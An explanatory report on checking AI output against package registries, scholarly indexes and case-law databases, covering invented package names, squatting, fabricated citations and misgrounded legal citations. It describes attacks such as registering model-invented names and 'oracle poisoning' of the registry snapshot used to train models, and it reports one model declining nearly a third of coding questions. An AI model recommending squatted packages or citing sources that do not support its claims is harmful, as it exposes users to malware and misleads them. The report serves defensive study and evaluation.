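| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77% | 5.64% | 2.74% | 3.39% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80% | 5.51% | 2.93% | 2.66% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02% | 5.95% | 2.67% | 2.15% |

GPT-5.4-mini has the highest rate per mention and the lowest per answer, mainly because it declined or returned no usable code for 31.5% of the questions. All five models did worse in Python than in JavaScript, the opposite of the 2024 result. DeepSeek V3.2, the only open model tested, falls within the range of the commercial models, so the large gap between open and commercial models in 2024 has closed among leading models. Churilov did not test the smaller open models that many people run on their own computers.

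It is less clear whether commercial models have improved. The new rates lie between the best model's rate in 2024, 3.59%, and that year's commercial average of 5.2%. But Churilov's earlier versions, which stayed closer to the 2024 method, counted several kinds of false alarm as invented package names, and the latest version removes them. Under the earlier method, the same answers give rates of 4.6% to 6.1%. If the 2024 figures contain similar errors, there may have been no improvement. The questions had also been public since January 2025, so the models may have seen them in training, which would make the new rates too low.

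How often models invent package names depends heavily on the questions they are asked. In Churilov's data, questions written by a language model led to invented packages at roughly twice the rate of questions from Stack Overflow. Hillah and colleagues found almost no invented packages when six models worked on ordinary tasks with well-known libraries. When Djire and colleagues put fabricated package names into the questions, the rate rose by up to 45 percentage points. A single percentage is therefore not very informative unless the kind of request is also reported.

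All five models that Churilov tested invented the same 104 package names, 88 for PyPI and 16 for npm. These make up less than 5% of the distinct invented names but 42% of all mentions of invented names. More than half differ from a real package's name by one character, so a programmer who glances at the code could easily miss the error. An attacker who registered one of these names could reach users of several companies' models at once, although the registries' rules prevent outsiders from registering many of them.

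### Old lists and mismatched names

The first three versions of Churilov's study looked names up in package lists from 2025. The fourth used live lookups and reported rates about a fifth lower for every model. It would be natural to conclude that the old lists were badly out of date, but most of the reduction came from better matching. Added up over the five models, the corrections were:

| Reason for removing a mention | Mentions | Share of those removed |
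|---|---|---|
| Correct import name of a real package | 906 | 57% |
| Name that no registry would accept | 305 | 19% |
| Package missing from the old list but already registered | 299 | 19% |
| Status unknown, or other reason | 82 | 5% |
| Total | 1,592 | 100% |

The count of invented mentions was 7,955 before the corrections. Outdated lists account for 299 of them, so newer lists alone would have lowered the count by less than 4%.

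The largest group of errors arises because a Python package can be installed under one name and imported under another. Programmers install the image library Pillow with `pip install Pillow` but load it in their code with `import PIL`. A verifier that looks up `PIL` as a package name is checking the wrong name, and improving the registry would not help. Churilov corrected this with a public mapping of about 1,157 import names to package names. Packages missing from the mapping still cause errors, so the new rates are probably still slightly too high. Names in the table's second row, such as those containing spaces or line breaks, could not be package names.

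Djire and colleagues describe another mismatch. Modules such as `os` and `json` come with Python, so a program that looks them up on PyPI may report them as invented. In their tests, this raised the reported rates of invented package names for Python by up to 9.4 percentage points. Churilov found no such errors among the original candidates. The size of the problem evidently depends on the code that extracts the names, even when two studies use the same registry.

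A live lookup can fail for reasons unrelated to the package. Churilov checked each registry with two different methods and counted a name as absent only if both found nothing in two rounds at least 12 hours apart. If a request timed out, the server returned an error or the methods disagreed, Churilov marked the name "unknown", and a release gate would abstain in such cases.

Churilov's study compares the date of each package with the date of the model's answer, and counts a name registered after the answer as invented. Without this rule, attackers could lower the measured rate of invented names by registering more of them. The rule does not catch squatted packages that already existed in April 2026. The study counts these as ordinary packages, and they would also pass an existence check in a release gate.

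### How many invented names people register

On 30 April 2026, Churilov accidentally published the list of names that all five models had invented, a day after sending it privately to PyPI's security team and to Socket, a software security company. The list stayed public until 7 November. Churilov used the mistake as a natural experiment on whether publishing invented names leads people to register them.

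By 7 November, people had registered 25 of the 2,282 invented names (1.1%): one of the 104 published names and 24 of the other 2,178. Churilov's main comparison, planned before any live lookup, was between the published names and similar names that exactly four of the five models had invented. People had registered none of the 87 published names in this comparison and two of the 101 similar names, a difference of −2.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval −6.9 to +2.5).

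Publishing the list had no detectable effect, but the test was weak. With groups of this size, it could reliably detect only a rise from 1% to about 10.5% or larger. One archived copy of the list had only 20 downloads, so few people may have seen it. The result does not show that publishing such lists widely is safe.

At least one of the 25 new packages carried malware, which npm removed. Two others were empty, and the publisher of one described it as a name reservation. Churilov did not inspect the remaining 22, so more of them could be malicious. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malware before the registries removed it.

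A live lookup would pass an invented name in roughly one in 2,500 to one in 1,800 package mentions, based on multiplying the rates of invention by the 1.1% of invented names that people registered. This assumes that models use the registered names as often as the other invented names, but an attacker would benefit if models used them more. The estimate also covers only the first six months, and the registered share can keep growing as long as models repeat the same names.

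Attackers can publish packages much faster than these numbers suggest. *Près de 800 paquets npm malveillants exploitent les hallucinations des IA* (Loupia, 2026) reports a campaign that put nearly 800 malicious packages on npm within 48 hours in August 2026. The article links the packages' plausible names to AI hallucinations, but people can make up plausible names too, so their plausibility does not show that the attackers took them from a model.

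### Wrong packages that exist

A registry lookup can confirm the wrong package even when that package is not malicious. *Slopsquatting* (Schipper, 2026) gives the example of a model that recommends `tabula` for extracting tables from PDF files. The PDF tool is called `tabula-py`, but PyPI also has a package named `tabula`, which formats text tables and had its last release in November 2012.

In *Names Can Hurt*, Raj and Sahu (2026) tried to measure how often small open models invent package names that a registry lookup would accept. They gave 300 Python requests to Llama 3.1 8B, with a larger Llama model taking over when it failed. About a third of the requests were adversarial, meant to get the models to invent something. They looked up each package name on PyPI, then used a classifier to check the names that existed for signs of a suspicious package. Of 823 verdicts, 179 were flags, including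 90 for names already on PyPI. Raj and Sahu conclude that about half of the models' inventions already exist there as squats or poor lookalikes, which a lookup alone would accept.

Their counts suggest a less alarming explanation for many of these flags. The name `PIL` accounts for 36 of the 90. It is the correct import name for Pillow, but PyPI also has a separate entry called `pil`, which the classifier flagged as suspicious. The import names of five other well-known libraries, including `tabula`, bring the total to 54. Raj and Sahu do not separate import statements from install commands in these counts, so up to 60% of the flags on existing names may concern correct code. They also say they have not checked every flagged package to see whether it is a squat or a legitimate niche project.

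Their detector has a table that translates import names, but consults it only when PyPI has no entry. This order is deliberate, because if the translation came first, a squat that used a popular import name could be mistaken for the real library and pass. However, it causes a false alarm whenever an import name matches the name of a different package, as with `PIL`. A verifier could avoid much of this problem by translating names from import statements and looking up names from install commands exactly as written. An agent that guesses what to install from an import statement would still need the stricter check.

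### Training that trusts the registry

When a gate accepts a squat, it makes a mistake about one output. Training against the same registry can build the mistake into the model. Spracklen, Aghazadeh and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Ghostbusters*, train models to stop inventing packages by using a stored copy of PyPI's list as the judge. The model writes code and names the packages it needs, and a program looks up each name. The training then minimises a sum of three terms:

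$$L = \lambda_1 L_{\text{valid}} + \lambda_2 L_{\text{invented}} + \lambda_3 L_{\text{rest}}$$

The first term makes names on the list more likely, the second makes names missing from it less likely, and the third keeps the remaining text close to what the model wrote before. Their weights λ were 1, 1.25 and 1, respectively. Once the model stops inventing names for a question, the system rewords the question and tries again, so that the model cannot succeed by memorising particular prompts.

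After Spracklen and colleagues trained a DeepSeek-Coder model with 7 billion parameters, the share of its recommended package names that were invented fell from 21.2% to 2.6%. In a version with 16 billion parameters, it fell from 27.8% to 6.1%. Average scores on coding tests rose slightly for the smaller model and dropped by about four points for the larger one. The starting rates were high because the researchers chose questions that provoke many invented names. The 40 test questions were variants of the 20 used in training, so the improvement on unrelated tasks may be smaller.

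If someone registers an invented name before the list is copied, the training counts the name as valid and makes the model more likely to produce it. Spracklen and colleagues call this *oracle poisoning*, a form of reference poisoning. The process cannot distinguish hostile registrations from honest ones, so the developers would see no warning, and the measured rate of invention would fall as expected. They derive the problem from the design of their method and do not test it experimentally. Given Churilov's 1% registration rate, the opportunity is probably uncommon, but the names a model invents most often come up first in this training and are also the ones an attacker would find first.

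After a registry removes a malicious package, a live lookup rejects the name again, but a model that has learned to recommend it will probably keep doing so until someone retrains it. The 23 names with a history of malware in Churilov's study show that models do suggest the names of removed packages, although there is no evidence that training against a registry caused those cases.

Training has an advantage over a gate because its effect remains when nobody checks the output. A developer could use both, ideally with separately maintained lists, because errors in a shared list would affect both the model and the gate.

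### Defences and what they cost

Spracklen and colleagues recommend training only on a registry snapshot audited for hostile entries. Even an unaudited snapshot gives some protection, because it cannot contain packages that appeared later. A complete list from the end of April 2026 would have rejected all 25 of the invented names that people registered over the following months, whereas a live lookup in November would have found entries for them. But old lists also reject legitimate new packages for the same reason. The lists in Churilov's earlier versions lacked 161 names that already belonged to packages when the models suggested them. Auditing is harder still, because nobody can inspect hundreds of thousands of packages by hand, and any audit starts to go out of date as soon as it is finished.

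A company can make the task manageable by checking names against its own list of approved packages, which PackMonitor can also use. This list is complete by definition because the check tests whether the company has approved a package, not whether the package exists. However, someone has to review each addition, and programmers have to wait for the decision, so the approach probably suits a bank better than a research group that tries new libraries every week.

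Requiring a minimum package age gives similar protection with less work. All 25 registered names in Churilov's study belonged to packages less than 180 days old on 7 November, so a live lookup with a 180-day minimum would have blocked them, along with every legitimate package of the same age. It would not have caught `tabula`, and an attacker can get past it by registering a name early enough. The age should be counted from a package's first release, because holding back every new version would delay security fixes.

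Hillah and colleagues treat youth as a reason for suspicion instead of a bar. One of their rules applies to packages that are less than 180 days old and name no author. It estimates the probability that such a package is bad as

$$\frac{3 + s}{10 + s + f}$$

where *s* is the number of flagged packages that reviewers have confirmed as bad and *f* is the number of false alarms. The estimate starts at 30%, a figure that the researchers chose by judgement, and would fall to 10% after 20 false alarms and no confirmed cases. Raj and Sahu's classifier makes a similar judgement, mostly from the number of maintainers and the presence of a link to the code on GitHub. They warn that it can flag honest new packages for months, and a squatter could supply convincing details. They did not test it against anyone who tried.

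Registries can also block people from registering certain names. PyPI's security team told Churilov that its existing rules left only 41 of the more than one hundred PyPI names on the original list open to registration. Blocking the rest of the shared names would be feasible, but a registry can only block names it knows about, and new models will generate others. Blocking a name also prevents honest developers from using it.

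npm replaces some malicious packages with harmless placeholders, which keep attackers from taking the names but are still registry entries. A verifier therefore has to read the entry as well as confirm that it exists. Thirteen of the npm names that Churilov's models suggested belonged to such placeholders at the time, and a simple existence check would have confirmed them all. Training that counted placeholders as valid would teach a model to recommend packages that do nothing. A registry that blocks names with a list of forbidden names avoids this problem because a blocked name has no entry.

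Checking who published a package gives stronger protection where the verifier knows whom to expect. On npm, an organisation can own a prefix and control who publishes under it, so an outsider cannot register `@opentelemetry/auto`, a name that a model invented. PyPI has no such prefixes. npm also offers Trusted Publishing, which ties a package's releases to a particular code repository. *npm Trusted Publishing flaw left 1,500 packages open to attackers* (Adebayo, 2026) describes a flaw that undermined this system for packages with about ten million downloads. Even a reliable system establishes only who the publisher is. A new project has no record to judge, and a well-known publisher's package can still be wrong for the task.

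These checks work best in a release gate that can refer uncertain cases to a person. It could reject names with no registry entry, release established packages from known publishers, and refer anything new, anonymous or reserved. The reviewers' workload depends on how many names are referred. Across 1,734 code samples, Hillah and colleagues' metadata rules added ten flags to those from a plain registry lookup, and all ten came from two packages. Both were real, and neither appeared in a public database of malicious packages when the researchers checked.

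## Citations checked against scholarly indexes

Citations are harder to check than package names, which a registry either lists or doesn't. A citation has a title, authors, a venue, a year and often an identifier, and some of these can be wrong while the rest are right. Also, no registry of scholarship is complete. The designer of a citation checker therefore has to decide how much mismatch to tolerate and how to treat a citation that has no match.

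Most checkers work in the same order. They first parse the reference into its title, authors and other parts. If it contains an identifier, they look that up. This is usually a DOI (digital object identifier), a permanent code that publishers register for each work, though preprints on the arXiv server have their own codes. The checker then searches for the title in one or more indexes. Crossref holds the records that publishers supply when they register DOIs. OpenAlex is a free index that combines Crossref's records with many other sources. Semantic Scholar is an index run by the Allen Institute for AI. Finally, the checker compares the citation with the best record it finds.

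Abbonato (2026), in *CheckIfExist*, describes a free tool of this kind. It scores the similarity of two titles *a* and *b* as

$$1 - \frac{\text{lev}(a,b)}{\max(|a|,|b|)}$$

where lev(*a*, *b*) is the smallest number of single-character changes that turns one title into the other, and |*a*| and |*b*| are their lengths. Eight changes between two 80-character titles give 90%. If the titles agree by more than 80% but the authors by less than 90%, the tool subtracts half a point for every percentage point of author agreement that is missing. A perfect title with none of the right authors therefore scores 50 out of 100, before further penalties.

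### How 17% became 0.14%

*Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (İlter, 2026), which corrects an earlier version of the same study, gives the most detailed account of how such a check can go wrong. The first version, from January 2026, reported that 17.0% of the citations in 50 recent survey papers on language models could not be traced to any source. The second version, from November, withdraws that figure and identifies 13 fabricated references among the 9,012 that could be checked, or 0.14% (95% confidence interval 0.08% to 0.25%).

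The error arose mainly because the first version extracted the papers' text from PDF files, which often lost the spaces between words. The pattern for recognising DOIs accepted letters, dots, colons and slashes, so when the space after a DOI was missing, it also captured the text that followed. The lookup failed for one valid DOI because the start of a web address was attached to its end. Of 154 citations that the first version labelled as broken links, 116 had extra text of this kind and 33 had lost the end of the DOI. The software also mistook pieces of tables and captions for references.

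İlter traced all 939 supposed phantoms back to the papers' source files:

| What the supposed phantom was | Citations |
|---|---|
| Real work, confirmed automatically | 652 |
| No matching reference in the paper's bibliography | 208 |
| Wrong identifier for a real work, non-scholarly source, or not checked | 42 |
| Reviewed by hand and not fabricated | 37 |
| Fabricated reference | 0 |

The first version also extracted no citations from 16 of the 50 papers. Those 16 papers contained a third of the references and nine of the 13 fabrications. None of the citations it extracted from the other papers matched the remaining four fabrications, so it missed all 13. It also raised 939 false alarms.

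As with the Python import names, the verifier was looking up the wrong strings, so the indexes were not at fault. For the second version, İlter read the bibliographies from the files that authors upload to arXiv, in which each reference is plain text. A release gate doesn't need to recover text from a PDF, because it checks what a model has just written.

### The corrected check as a detector

The new pipeline marked a reference as verified if its title was at least 85% similar to a record's, as a partial match between 50% and 85%, and as not found below that. If the identifier belonged to a different work and the title search also failed, the reference counted as an identifier mismatch. The first pass produced 37 references that were not found and 12 mismatches, and İlter treated these 49 as candidate fabrications. Later review by hand shows how good the candidates were:

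| | Fabricated | Not shown to be fabricated | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 5 | 44 | 49 |
| Not flagged | 8 | 8,955 | 8,963 |
| Total | 13 | 8,999 | 9,012 |

The precision, the share of flags that were right, is 5/49, or about 10%. The recall, the share of fabrications that the check flagged, is 5/13, or about 38%. Blocking the 49 flagged references would have lowered the fabricated share of the remaining references only from 0.144% to 0.089%. With only 13 fabrications, a 95% interval for the recall runs from 18% to 64%, and even this interval is too narrow because 11 of the 13 came from two papers.

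Most flags were wrong mainly because errors were rare, as with VeriFin's rejections of GPT-5.5's answers. The first pass flagged only 0.5% of the references that were not fabricated. Errors are much more common in text that comes straight from a model. In *GHOSTCITE*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models for citations in 40 areas of computer science, and between 14% and 95% were invalid, depending on the model. If İlter's first pass had the same error rates on the output of the best of those models, about 93% of its flags would be correct. But it would miss most of the invalid citations, and the ones it missed would make up 9% of the citations it released. For checking AI drafts, its 38% recall is therefore a much bigger problem than its 10% precision.

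The eight missed fabrications were all partial matches. A gate that also blocked partial matches would have caught them, but it would have flagged 326 references and its precision would have fallen to 4%.

### Chimeric references

İlter calls nine of the 13 fabrications *chimeric*. Their parts are plausible and some belong to real publications, but together they describe a work that does not exist. ContrastiveMix, for example, is a real short paper by Do, Lee and Hwang on searching for information across languages. The fabricated citation lists it as a long paper by Lin, Chen and Liu on understanding speech that mixes languages.

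Two of the nine give the correct arXiv identifier but get other details of the paper wrong. One cites CodeMixBench with two extra authors, an altered title and a conference as its venue. The other cites Self-Refine, a well-known method for getting models to improve their own answers, with an invented author list and "with GPT-4" added to the title. A lookup that tests only whether the identifier exists would confirm both, and a reader who followed either link would find a real paper on the right subject. Both citations reached the review queue only because İlter's pipeline also compared titles.

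İlter then ran a second search that compared authors, to catch what the title check had missed. It found 67 references with a similar or identical title but different authors. Only four of these were fabricated, and only two were chimeric. Five more chimeric references had titles so altered that the search did not find the real work, and the other two chimeric references looked like retitled papers because the authors matched.

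This probably understates the value of comparing authors, so the 0.14% is better read as a minimum. The second search covered only references that had failed the first pass, and the first pass ignored authors. A citation with an exact real title and invented authors would have counted as verified and not been checked again. In *Testing Our Foundations*, Denny, Barbre and colleagues (2027) identified 30 hallucinated references in computing education papers, 17 of which combined a real title with at least some false authors. One had the correct title, venue and DOI of a paper on AI code generation, but credited it to three prominent researchers who had not written it.

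Nobody knows for certain how the 13 fabrications arose. A person working from memory or a faulty reference manager could produce some of the same errors. But the same two invented co-authors appear on more than one entry, others credit stock names such as "Smith, George; Huang, Lisa", and one lists "The AI Guy" as an author. İlter considers unrelated human errors a less plausible explanation for the two worst papers.

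### What counts as invalid

Xu and colleagues also checked 2.2 million citations in 56,381 papers from eight conferences on AI and computer security, published between 2020 and 2025. They found 739 invalid citations, or 0.03% of the total, about a quarter of İlter's rate of 0.14% of references. Counted by paper, they report that 1.07% contain an invalid citation. İlter's rate by paper is 8%, because four of the 50 surveys contain a fabrication.

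The definitions differ too. Xu and colleagues used software to flag a citation when no record had a title at least 90% similar, and research assistants then searched for each flagged work by hand. The team counted 603 works as invalid because it could not trace them, and another 136 because they were real works cited with wrong details, mostly wrong titles. İlter would not count most of those 136 as fabricated. Sixteen papers, for instance, cite a real method called AugMix under the same wrong title, apparently because a conference website's "cite" button supplies it. But checking titles alone misses any citation that has a real title and invented authors.

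Much of the 1.07% also has nothing to do with AI. The share of papers with an invalid citation averaged 0.89% from 2020 to 2024, a period that begins well before ChatGPT, and rose to 1.61% in 2025.

Xu and colleagues checked 400 of the citations the software had accepted and found no invalid ones. By the same calculation as for VeriFin's clean record, this rules out only error rates above about 0.75%. In a collection of this size, a 0.75% error rate would mean more than 16,000 missed invalid citations, about 22 times as many as they found.

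Other audits use different criteria. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, measured how much the share of untraceable titles among 111 million references had risen since ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. They assumed that ordinary errors had stayed constant and did not try to classify each reference. Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem (2026), in *Phantom References*, counted works that don't exist and author lists that are substantially wrong, but ignored wrong years and venues.

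| Audit | What counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| İlter | Works shown not to exist, including chimeras | 0.14% of references in 50 surveys |
| Xu and colleagues | Untraceable works and real works with wrong details | 0.03% of citations, 1.07% of papers |
| Zhao and colleagues | Rise in untraceable titles since November 2022 | From 0.21% of references (bioRxiv) to 1.91% (SSRN) in August 2025 |
| Russinovich and colleagues | Non-existent works and substantially wrong author lists | Two or more in about 5% of 2025 papers at NeurIPS and USENIX Security |
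| Denny and colleagues | References with provably invented details | 30 references in 14 papers |

In papers from 2025, Russinovich and colleagues find two or more bad references about three times as often as Xu and colleagues find at least one, even though the eight conferences Xu and colleagues studied include NeurIPS and USENIX Security. The difference probably comes largely from counting false author lists, and some of it may come from false alarms by the software.

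### Five tools on 104 references

Badalova and Mayr (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, tested five checking tools in July 2026, including CheckIfExist and RefChecker, which Russinovich and colleagues built for their audit. The test set had 104 references from three documents. They had checked these by hand and classed 33 as problematic. Their definition of "problematic" is the broadest of all, because it includes wrong venues, incorrect DOIs and confusion over whether a paper has been published, as well as works that nobody could find.

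| Tool | Problematic references caught (of 33) | Sound references flagged (of 71) | Flags that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 | 47% |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 | 48% |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 | 51% |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 | 31% |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 | 47% |

About half of RefChecker's flags were wrong, even though nearly a third of the references were problematic. HalRef flagged 75% of the sound references and 73% of the problematic ones, so it did no better than chance on this test. HalRef is designed for PDFs in the format of one group of conferences, which may partly explain its result. The sample is small, and 26 of the 33 problematic references come from a single document. But if RefChecker flagged sound references in İlter's 50 surveys at the same rate as in this test, it would raise more than 4,500 false alarms, compared with 13 fabrications in the surveys.

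Asking a language model to judge the citations did not work better. Xu and colleagues gave their 13 models 100 entries, half of them invalid, and the average accuracy was 38%, worse than guessing. The Decoder's *Hallucinated references are passing peer review at top AI conferences* reports that GPT-5.2 flagged nearly half of the legitimate citations. Newer models may well do better, especially if they can query an index directly.

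### Whose true citations a strict gate blocks

A strict gate applies the closed-world assumption and rejects any citation it cannot find. Zhao and colleagues matched 95.1% of references to entries in Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex at the first attempt. After they removed non-academic sources and repaired badly parsed titles, 1.54% remained unmatched, including the invented ones. If these references were spread evenly, a paper with 50 citations would have a better than even chance of containing at least one unmatched reference.

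Index coverage varies by language. *Evaluating the Linguistic Coverage of OpenAlex* (Céspedes, Kozlowski and colleagues, 2024) compares OpenAlex with Web of Science, an older index that charges for access. English accounts for 75% of the articles from 2000 to 2020 in OpenAlex and more than 96% of those in Web of Science. Japanese papers are 31 times as frequent in OpenAlex as in Web of Science, and Korean papers 60 times. Indonesian makes up more than 1% of OpenAlex and is almost absent from Web of Science. These figures compare the two indexes only with each other, so they don't show how much of all published work either one covers. But a check that relied on Web of Science would reject almost every citation of an Indonesian-language article.

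Coverage also varies with a paper's age. Abbonato warns, without giving figures, that Crossref may lack older works, while OpenAlex is missing recent Chinese papers. In *Understanding discrepancies in the coverage of OpenAlex*, Zheng, Miao and colleagues (2025) found that about 60% to 70% of OpenAlex's papers from China for 2003 to 2011 came from CNKI, the country's largest bibliographic database. That share fell to 34.7% in 2014 and almost to zero by 2016. A strict gate would therefore be more likely to accept a citation of a Chinese-language article from 2009 than one from 2019. Even in the better years, OpenAlex held only a small and erratic share of the CNKI articles from China's two leading universities.

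An operator could measure coverage separately for each language and abstain where it is poor, but OpenAlex's language labels are unreliable. Céspedes and colleagues checked samples by hand and estimate that 14.7% of papers have the wrong label, and that about 5.5 million Chinese articles are listed as English.

İlter's review queue is the best evidence of which types of document the check fails on. Of the 326 references that the software could not confirm, 226 were real scholarly works, and 79 were blog posts, technical reports, theses and similar material. Releasing only confirmed citations would have blocked about 17 real scholarly works for every fabrication. The references came from surveys of language model research, most of which is in English and online, so the ratio is probably worse in many other subjects. Zhao and colleagues note that their method also works less well for small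 venues and heavily mathematical papers. Some fields omit titles from their references. Zhao and colleagues excluded references without titles, which made up 18.2% of their data, but a pre-release check would need a rule for handling them.

Errors in the index can also cause correct citations to be rejected. Denny and colleagues examined 828 apparent author errors in detail and found that in 229 the published PDF was correct and the publisher's data was wrong. Special characters were often the cause, as when "Chesñevar" became "Ches nevar". Researchers whose names contain such characters are therefore more likely to have correct citations of their work rejected.

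If the check only holds back a draft, rejecting a real citation by mistake wastes some time. The same mistake can do much more harm when the check is used on a person's submission, because some venues now reject papers over fabricated references and arXiv has proposed long bans for authors who submit them.

### Invented works that acquire entries

Google Scholar covers more than the open indexes, but some of its entries have no matching document. Tay (2025) explains in *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025* that when Google Scholar cannot match a cited work to a document, it may create an entry from the reference alone, labelled "CITATION". This is useful for books and articles that exist only in print, but an invented work can get an entry in the same way, and people who see the entry may cite the work again.

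Tay describes one such work with 43 citations. Some of the citing papers are dated 2019 and 2021, before ChatGPT, so the original mistake may have been human, although the papers are so poor that Tay does not fully trust the dates. Tay asked the free version of ChatGPT to find the work, and it answered that the work existed, pointing to a web page from another journal that had cited it.

Zhao and colleagues looked for this pattern across all their data and found that the share of references with no traceable publication that still appear in Google Scholar because other papers cite them has risen steeply since 2024. Some of these references must be to real but obscure works, and a single mention in another paper was enough for a reference to be counted. But there is no obvious reason for obscure works to have become much more common in 2024, so invented references probably account for most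 of the rise.

The same study shows how a check can fail. Zhao and colleagues accepted a work as real if its Google Scholar entry had at least three citations, a threshold they chose because a hallucinated reference might be listed only because one paper cited it. The invented work with 43 citations would pass, and so would AugMix under its wrong title, which has 220. A lenient rule makes sense for estimating the minimum size of a problem, but it would be a weakness in a release gate. Such errors can pass without anyone attacking the index, but an attacker might also get an invented work accepted by posting three papers that cite it where Google Scholar finds them.

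OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar appear not to create entries from unmatched references, according to Tay. However, their loose matching can attach an invented reference to a real paper with a similar title.

### Remedies

The easiest improvement is to add a separate "not checked" verdict for failed lookups, like the "unknown" that Churilov used for package names. In İlter's second search, some services slowed down or blocked automated queries, and 23 references received this verdict. Sixteen were real scholarly works, seven were web pages, reports or similar material, and none was fabricated. The gate should hold such citations and try again later, because releasing them would let fabricated ones through whenever a server was slow.

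Searching several indexes fills some of the gaps, but agreement between them is weaker evidence than it seems, because they share data. CheckIfExist gives up to ten extra points when Crossref, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex list the same authors. OpenAlex takes many of its records from Crossref, so one publisher's mistake can appear in both. The tool also treats an author as possibly fabricated if any of the three records omits the name. Zheng and colleagues found 1,621 CNKI papers for which OpenAlex lists only the first author. If another index has the full list, the tool would flag every real co-author of such a paper as possibly fabricated.

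Comparing authors is still worthwhile, because no other check catches an invented author list under a real title. Every citation should get this check, even when its title and identifier match, and a mismatch should lead to a closer look rather than a rejection. Denny and colleagues flagged 1,278 references for having too few authors in common with the publisher's record. In 450 of them, the software had matched the wrong work. Among the other 828, most of the genuine author errors were missing co-authors.

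Checking a venue's own table of contents can settle cases that a general index cannot, because the table of contents is complete. One paper cited an article called "Heimdallr" in the proceedings of a 2021 conference on operating systems. Xu and colleagues checked the proceedings and found that the article wasn't there. Denny and colleagues similarly showed that no paper in a cited volume began on the cited page. Software could run such checks wherever the publisher posts full contents, and this would expose many chimeric references, which usually name a specific venue.

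People still have to check the remainder, but their review has to target particular citations. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 85% of invented references in biology preprints survived into the journal version, so ordinary peer review rarely removes them. İlter's queue of 326 references averaged six or seven per survey, out of an average of 186, and only 46 of the 326 needed a search beyond the records already found. One person can do that, although İlter had help from Claude and no second reviewer checked the verdicts. The work grows quickly with scale, and sixteen assistants needed about a month to check the 2,530 citations that Xu and colleagues flagged.

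Developers can also avoid most of these problems by not letting the model write citations. In a design that Tay describes, the system retrieves passages from an index and the model cites them only by a code. Ordinary software checks that the code belongs to a retrieved passage, then fills in the title and authors from the index. This prevents chimeric references, apart from errors already in the index, but the model can still cite a real paper for something the paper does not say. It also makes the coverage problem harder to notice. If a strict gate rejects a Korean article because the index lacks it, someone can question the rejection, but a system that cites only from its index will never mention the article.

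## Legal authorities checked against case-law databases

Lawyers support their arguments by citing *authorities*, mostly statutes and earlier court decisions. In 2023 a New York judge sanctioned two lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* for filing a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had invented. A database lookup catches most invented cases, but gaps in coverage cause false alarms. The main American databases, Westlaw and Lexis, charge for access, and CourtListener, a large free collection, is incomplete. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) tested how AI agents checked passages from legal briefs, which included 132 real citations with no match in a CourtListener lookup. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 65.9% of these citations as hallucinated, and GPT-5 flagged 25%. Canada's free database, CanLII, has nearly all judgments since 2001, so treating a missing case as invented is much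 safer there.

Confirming that a case exists does not show that it supports the claim it is cited for. A public tracker of court matters involving AI hallucinations had 2,203 entries by October 2026. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) reports that 933 of them involved a real authority cited for something it does not support.

### Real cases with the wrong holding

Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) measured this problem in commercial research tools in *Hallucination-Free?*. The tools retrieve documents from the vendor's database and give them to a language model, which writes an answer with citations. The team publicly registered its 202 legal questions in advance so that nobody could choose questions to suit the results. Legal experts then compared each answer with its sources. Another expert independently graded 48 of the answers and reached the same verdict in 85% of cases.

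Magesh and colleagues counted an answer as a hallucination if it was *incorrect*, meaning it contained anything false, or *misgrounded*, meaning it was true but cited a source that did not support it. For example, an answer that the Constitution protects same-sex marriage would be misgrounded if it cited *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning. The researchers classed refusals and true answers without sources as incomplete.

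| Tool, spring 2024 | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated share of complete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% | 46% |

The last column, derived from the others, shows that Ask Practical Law AI matched Lexis+ AI's 17% hallucination rate only because it left so many questions without a complete answer. GPT-4, which had no database, hallucinated on 43% of the questions, according to LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026). The vendors have since changed or replaced these products, so the rates are mainly of historical interest.

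Checking that a cited case exists does not catch a wrong account of what the court decided. One of Westlaw's answers cited *Doo v. Packwood*, a 1968 California appeal about land sold on condition that nobody run a grocery store there. According to the tool, the court found the restriction potentially unfair and unenforceable. The case is real, the citation is accurate and the subject is right, but the trial court had found the restriction unenforceable and the appeal court reversed that finding. The tool made the same mistake with *Chizmar v. Mackie*, where it credited the Supreme Court of Alaska with a ruling that the court had overturned.

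Appeal opinions can easily lead to this error because they describe the decision under review before accepting or rejecting it, and they also set out the losing side's arguments. A verifier that sees only a retrieved passage may therefore find words that match the claim exactly, even though the court rejected them. The verifier has to identify the *holding*, the court's own ruling on the legal point.

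Magesh and colleagues judged grounding only when an answer was correct, so they counted the *Doo* answer only as incorrect, although it also misused its source. Their totals therefore don't show how many citations lacked support. They found that reasoning errors contributed to 61% of Westlaw's hallucinations, often when the tool had retrieved relevant documents. For Lexis+ AI, the most common cause was poor retrieval, at 47%.

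### What the vendors had promised

LexisNexis had advertised "hallucination-free" linked legal citations. In its reply, *Stanford Study Finds Lexis+ AI Provides Accurate Responses*, the company wrote that its promise was "not perfection, but that all linked legal citations are hallucination-free". Its product chief told Legal Dive that "linked" meant a user could review the reference through a hyperlink. On this reading, the company guaranteed only that the cited document exists, not that it supports the answer.

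A vendor can easily keep such a promise without providing useful answers. When the researchers asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional, it linked to a real case that another judge had decided. LLRX's *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors* documents that LexisNexis later retitled a blog post looking back on the product's launch and removed its opening paragraph, which had repeated the "hallucination-free" claim.

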